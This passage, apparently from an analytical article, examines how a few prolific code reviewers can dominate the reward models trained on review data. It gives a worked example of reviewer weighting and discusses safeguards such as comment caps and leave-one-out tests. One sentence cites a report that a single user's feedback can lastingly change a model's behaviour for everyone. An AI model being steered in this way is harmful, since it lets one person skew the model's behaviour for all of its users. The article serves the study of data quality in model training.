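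Linux also relies on a few experts. *Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examines a sample of 228 email threads from 2024 about Linux memory management. Maintainers wrote 36.4% of the replies, and a single maintainer wrote 13.7% of the maintainers' replies. More than half of the proposed patches got no review. One possible reason is that most developers don't feel confident enough to review complex changes outside their own area, in which case the concentration partly reflects real differences in expertise.

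In a separate sample of replies from the past decade, 40.0% were mainly about design and 11.8% about style. Some design comments state facts, such as which low-level operation is safe in a given place, but others involve trade-offs on which experts might disagree. A model trained on this record would learn both the facts and the trade-offs from the same small group.

Projects can also concentrate reviewing on purpose. On GitHub, a CODEOWNERS file names the people responsible for particular files, and GitHub automatically asks them to review changes to those files. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) compared projects before and after they adopted the file. In the year after adoption, the named owners did 26% more review work per pull request and 36% more approving and merging. Their share of all reviews rose from 20% to 25%, and their share of approvals and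 merges from 29% to 36%. The total number of reviews per pull request hardly changed, so the owners mostly took over work from others.

This doesn't mean reviewing became more concentrated overall. The share done by developers who had written much of the code fell from 45% to 32%, and the share done by everyone else rose from 35% to 43%. Lulla and colleagues had no comparison group of projects without such a file, so other changes around the same time could explain part of the shift.

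Their study also found that 79% of the individually named owners were not among their project's 100 most frequent committers. Weights based on authorship would give many of these people almost no influence, even though their projects chose them to look after the code.

### Ten reviewers and 1,000 comments

Suppose a company trains a reward model on 1,000 comments from ten reviewers. Ana and her colleague Carla review far more than anyone else and write 400 comments each. Ben and the other seven write 25 each. A useful measure of how widely the influence is spread is the effective number of reviewers:

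effective number = 1 / Σ (share of training weight)²

The effective number of reviewers is 10 when ten reviewers have equal shares and 1 when one reviewer has all the weight. Here Ana and Carla each have a share of 0.4 and the other eight each have 0.025, so the sum of squares is 2 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.000625 = 0.325, and the effective number is 1 / 0.325 ≈ 3.1.

Now suppose the trainer weights each comment by its reviewer's ownership, which is 0.4 for Ana and Carla and 0.05 for the rest. (Ownership can add up to more than 1 because several people may review the same pull request.) Ana and Carla then have 160 units of weight each and the others have 1.25 each, so the effective number of reviewers falls to 2.1.

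Suppose all the comments are about function length. Ana and Carla always want short helpers, and the other eight reviewers always want inline code. A Bradley–Terry reward model that isn't given the reviewer's identity predicts that helpers will win as often as they do in the weighted data.

| Weighting | Effective number of reviewers | Predicted preference for helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Every comment counts once | 3.1 | 80% |
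| Lin and Thongtanunam's formula | 2.7 | 85% |
| Ownership as the weight | 2.1 | 97% |
| At most 50 comments per reviewer, no ownership weights | 9.0 | 33% |
| At most 50 comments per reviewer, then ownership as the weight | 3.1 | 80% |

Eight of the ten reviewers want inline code, but the model favors helpers unless the trainer caps the number of comments per reviewer. The last row shows that this cap does little if the trainer then applies strong weights. To limit one reviewer's influence, the trainer has to cap each reviewer's total weight after all the adjustments.

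If each reviewer's taste is a random draw with a standard deviation of 1, the weighted average of their tastes has a standard deviation of 1/√(effective number of reviewers), which is 0.69 for an effective number of 2.1, 0.57 for 3.1 and 0.33 for 9.0. When the effective number is small, the model's style depends heavily on who the reviewers happen to be.

A low effective number of reviewers doesn't prove harm. If Carla preferred inline code, the number would still be 3.1, but her comments would cancel out Ana's on this question. The number can also be high for a large dataset but low for individual projects or topics. If 500 projects each had one dominant reviewer, the overall number might be 500, but each project's conventions would still come from one person. Trainers should therefore calculate the number for each project and, if they can, for each topic.

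### How one reviewer comes to dominate

One reviewer's taste can dominate without anyone deciding it should, simply because that reviewer writes a large share of the comments. This also undoes some of the benefit of averaging across reviewers. Ben's inconsistency between Monday and Friday does little harm if he writes 2.5% of the comments, but if he writes 40%, a bad month could shape the model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a similar concern about changes in a rater's condition during labelling and proposes ways to audit for them, but it is still a hypothesis that such changes distort trained models.

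Weighting comments by ownership adds to the effect of volume, because people who review a lot have high reviewing ownership by definition. Their influence then rises faster than their number of comments.

A third way one reviewer's taste can dominate is through a rule that starts from that person's comments, as could happen with Bugbot. If Ana wrote three comments about function length in a year, they would have little effect on a pooled reward, but a rule based on them would apply to every pull request in the project.

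A reviewer's taste can dominate through the authority to block merges, and trainers are most likely to miss this route. Suppose three colleagues approve a long function, but Ana requests changes and the project requires her approval. The author splits the function into helpers. The training data now has one comparison in favour of helpers and none against, because approvals don't produce a second version to compare. Eventually, authors write short functions before Ana sees them, so the merged code reflects her taste without any comment that a trainer could trace back to her.

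GitHub lets a project require a named owner's approval before a merge, but Lulla and colleagues don't report how many projects do so. In the projects they studied, a named owner reviewed, approved or merged only 19% of pull requests, partly because many pull requests don't touch the owners' files. But the median project named one individual owner, so where approval is required, one person may often have a veto.

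### How a taste spreads to other projects

Suppose the company uses its reward model to train a coding model for all its projects, including a new one, R, which has no reviews yet. R's team has never discussed function length, but the pooled reward still scores helpers, the style Ana and Carla prefer, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher than inline code, as in the first row of the table. If the coding model wrote each style half the time before training, it writes helpers 80% of the time after training at strength β = 1 in the earlier formula, and 94% at β = 2.

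The taste may then reinforce itself. Most reviewers in R have no strong view on function length, so they approve the helpers. If those approvals go into the next round of training, they look like independent support for short functions. R's files also fill up with short functions, and a model that matches the surrounding code will write more of them. Nobody has measured this loop in code review, but each step follows from how the systems work.

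Reward models may also exaggerate the tastes they learn. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on the same human comparisons of chat answers. It compared how strongly certain features of an answer, such as its style, correlated with people's choices and with the models' choices. It concluded that the models often rely on such features more than people do, and can turn weak patterns in the data into strong preferences. If the same holds for code, a model could turn reviewers' slight preference for helper functions into a strong one.

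In an extreme case, *LLM Hypnosis* reports that a single ordinary user's feedback can lastingly change a model's behaviour for everyone who uses it.

### Do models learn the task or the annotator?

The clearest evidence that models fit prolific annotators comes from language tasks. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three language-understanding datasets in which a few hired workers had written most of the examples. Models did better when their input included the identity of the worker who wrote each example. They could also recognise the most productive workers from their examples, and they often did worse on examples by workers who hadn't contributed to the training data.

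These results show that a model can learn a worker's habits and still appear to have learned the task if the same workers wrote the test. This can happen with ordinary workers. *Cascading Biases* (2022) found signs that most annotators used mental shortcuts at least some of the time.

The effect could be weaker in code review than in these datasets, because reviewers respond to code that somebody else wrote, which limits what they can say. But Hajari and colleagues' figures suggest that reviews are about as concentrated as such datasets tend to be, and one reviewer often handles the same files for years, which could strengthen the effect. A model could then learn that comments on a certain folder ask for helpers, which may be only one reviewer's habit, and appear to understand the folder. Lin and Thongtanunam's test on separate projects guards against much of this. Many tests on a company's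 own data would not, because they use later pull requests handled by the same reviewers.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The cap of 50 comments raises the effective number of reviewers from 3.1 to 9.0, but it discards 700 of the 1,000 comments, all from Ana and Carla, who may well be the best reviewers. Trainers can avoid most of the loss by keeping every comment and giving each of Ana's and Carla's a weight of 50/400, or one-eighth. The effective number is still 9.0, and the model still trains on all their bug reports, though it learns less from each. It would be better to cap only comments about style, because the number of comments Ana has written doesn't affect whether her crash reports are correct. Unlike a worst-group objective, a cap also doesn't require trainers to know which reviewers share views.

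Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on annotators who are not in the training data. For code review, the trainer would leave out all of one reviewer's comments and then measure how well the model predicts that reviewer's choices. If it does much worse than on familiar reviewers of similar code, it has probably learned personal habits. Other reviewers' comments from the same project stay in the training data, because a model tested on an entirely new project may fail only because the conventions are new.

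This test is difficult for small teams. Leaving out Ana removes 40% of the comments, so the model may do worse just because it has less to learn from. Leaving out Ben removes little training data, but his 25 comments are too few for a precise result. The trainer could leave out each reviewer in turn and average the results, which would take ten training runs.

Retraining without one reviewer measures that person's influence more directly. The trainer removes Ana's comments, retrains the reward model, and checks how far its scores move on code from projects she has never reviewed. The comparison needs a control run with 400 randomly chosen comments removed, since any model changes somewhat when it loses data. Reward models usually take less compute to train than coding models, so a company could run this test for its five or ten busiest reviewers, though not for the more than 10,000 accounts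 in Lin and Thongtanunam's training data.

The method can miss a taste that several busy reviewers share. In the example, removing Ana lowers the predicted preference for helpers from 80% to only 67%, because Carla wants them too. Removing both reviewers lowers it to zero. Retraining also can't remove Ana's influence on the code that authors wrote to satisfy her.

A project can also require a second reviewer's support before a comment becomes a rule. The Linux researchers' system, FLINT, collects the information this would need. It extracts rules from past email discussions, keeps a record of each rule's source and author, and gives each rule a "diversity level":

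diversity level = 10 × √(number of authors × number of threads)

FLINT uses the level to avoid losing detail when it merges similar rules, with a threshold of 30. Three reviewers in three threads reach 30, but so does one reviewer in nine threads, so the level would be a poor safeguard against a persistent reviewer, although Lin and colleagues didn't design it as one. A project that wants a second opinion should count reviewers separately and require at least two.

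Requiring a second reviewer to support each rule causes problems when only one person has the relevant knowledge. If Carla is the only reviewer who understands how two parts of the program share memory, nobody can second her warning about it. In such cases, a failing test or a past bug report should count as support. Many projects also have only one active reviewer, so a strict requirement would stop them from making any rules. When there is a second reviewer, they should give their opinion before reading the first one's, or they may agree only out of politeness.

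The most thorough remedy is to spread reviews across more people. Hajari and colleagues simulated this on more than 80,000 past reviews, replacing one of the actual reviewers in each with the person a given method recommended. They measured how many of the changed files the reviewers already knew, how concentrated the work was, and how many files were known to at most one active developer. The table shows the average changes across the five projects.

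| Who gets the review | Reviewers' knowledge of the files | Concentration of work | Files known to at most one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who reviewed the files most in the past | +14.6% | +7.3% | +59.7% |
| People who would learn the most | −41.3% | −20.2% | +71.5% |
| Recent experts with few open reviews | +7.4% | −11.3% | +45.9% |
| The same experts, except that committed learners get changes to little-known files | +3.0% | −12.4% | −27.6% |

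Sending reviews to whoever would learn the most spreads the work, but those reviewers know far less about the files. It also leaves more files at risk, because many of the new reviewers soon leave the project. The last method does best overall. In Rust, it lowers the share of reviews done by the busiest 20% of reviewers from 84% to 68%, so that group would still supply most of the training data.

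The simulation assumes that the chosen people would agree to do the reviews and learn from them as much as the actual reviewers did. It also doesn't measure the quality of their comments. Still, it suggests that a project can reduce concentration somewhat without losing expertise. Projects have reason to do this even if they never train a model, because files that only one person knows become a problem when that person leaves.

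### When a maintainer's view should prevail

A maintainer might reply that none of this is a problem within her own project. Ana is responsible for P's code, fixes it when it breaks, and will probably stay longer than most contributors. Someone has to settle questions with no right answer, and a project that consistently follows one person's taste is easier to read than one that follows ten people's tastes at random. Contributors to open-source projects can also copy the code and start their own version if they disagree strongly enough.

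This is a good argument for unequal votes. A contributor who has sent P two patches shouldn't have the same say on its style as someone who maintains it. But the argument depends on Ana having authority in P, and her 400 comments don't prove that she does. Ben maintains P too. If he reviews less because he spends his time fixing bugs, weighting by comment count will favor Ana's preference in a disagreement that P's maintainers have never settled. For questions of taste, declared roles are a better basis for weights than activity.

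Ana's authority also extends only to P. In the earlier formula r = s + d, s is the score shared by all projects and d is one project's departure from it. Her preference for helpers belongs in P's d, and it should enter s only if reviewers in other projects independently want the same thing. Her report of a crash belongs in s, because a crash is a defect in R too. A trainer who pools all her comments without the repository's name puts everything in s, so her preferences also affect scores in other projects.

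Even within P, her view shouldn't override evidence. If she insists that a function is safe and a test shows that it crashes, the test result should take precedence, even if she owns the code. Where her taste does prevail, it should be through a written rule that carries her name and that a successor can delete, not through extra weight in training.
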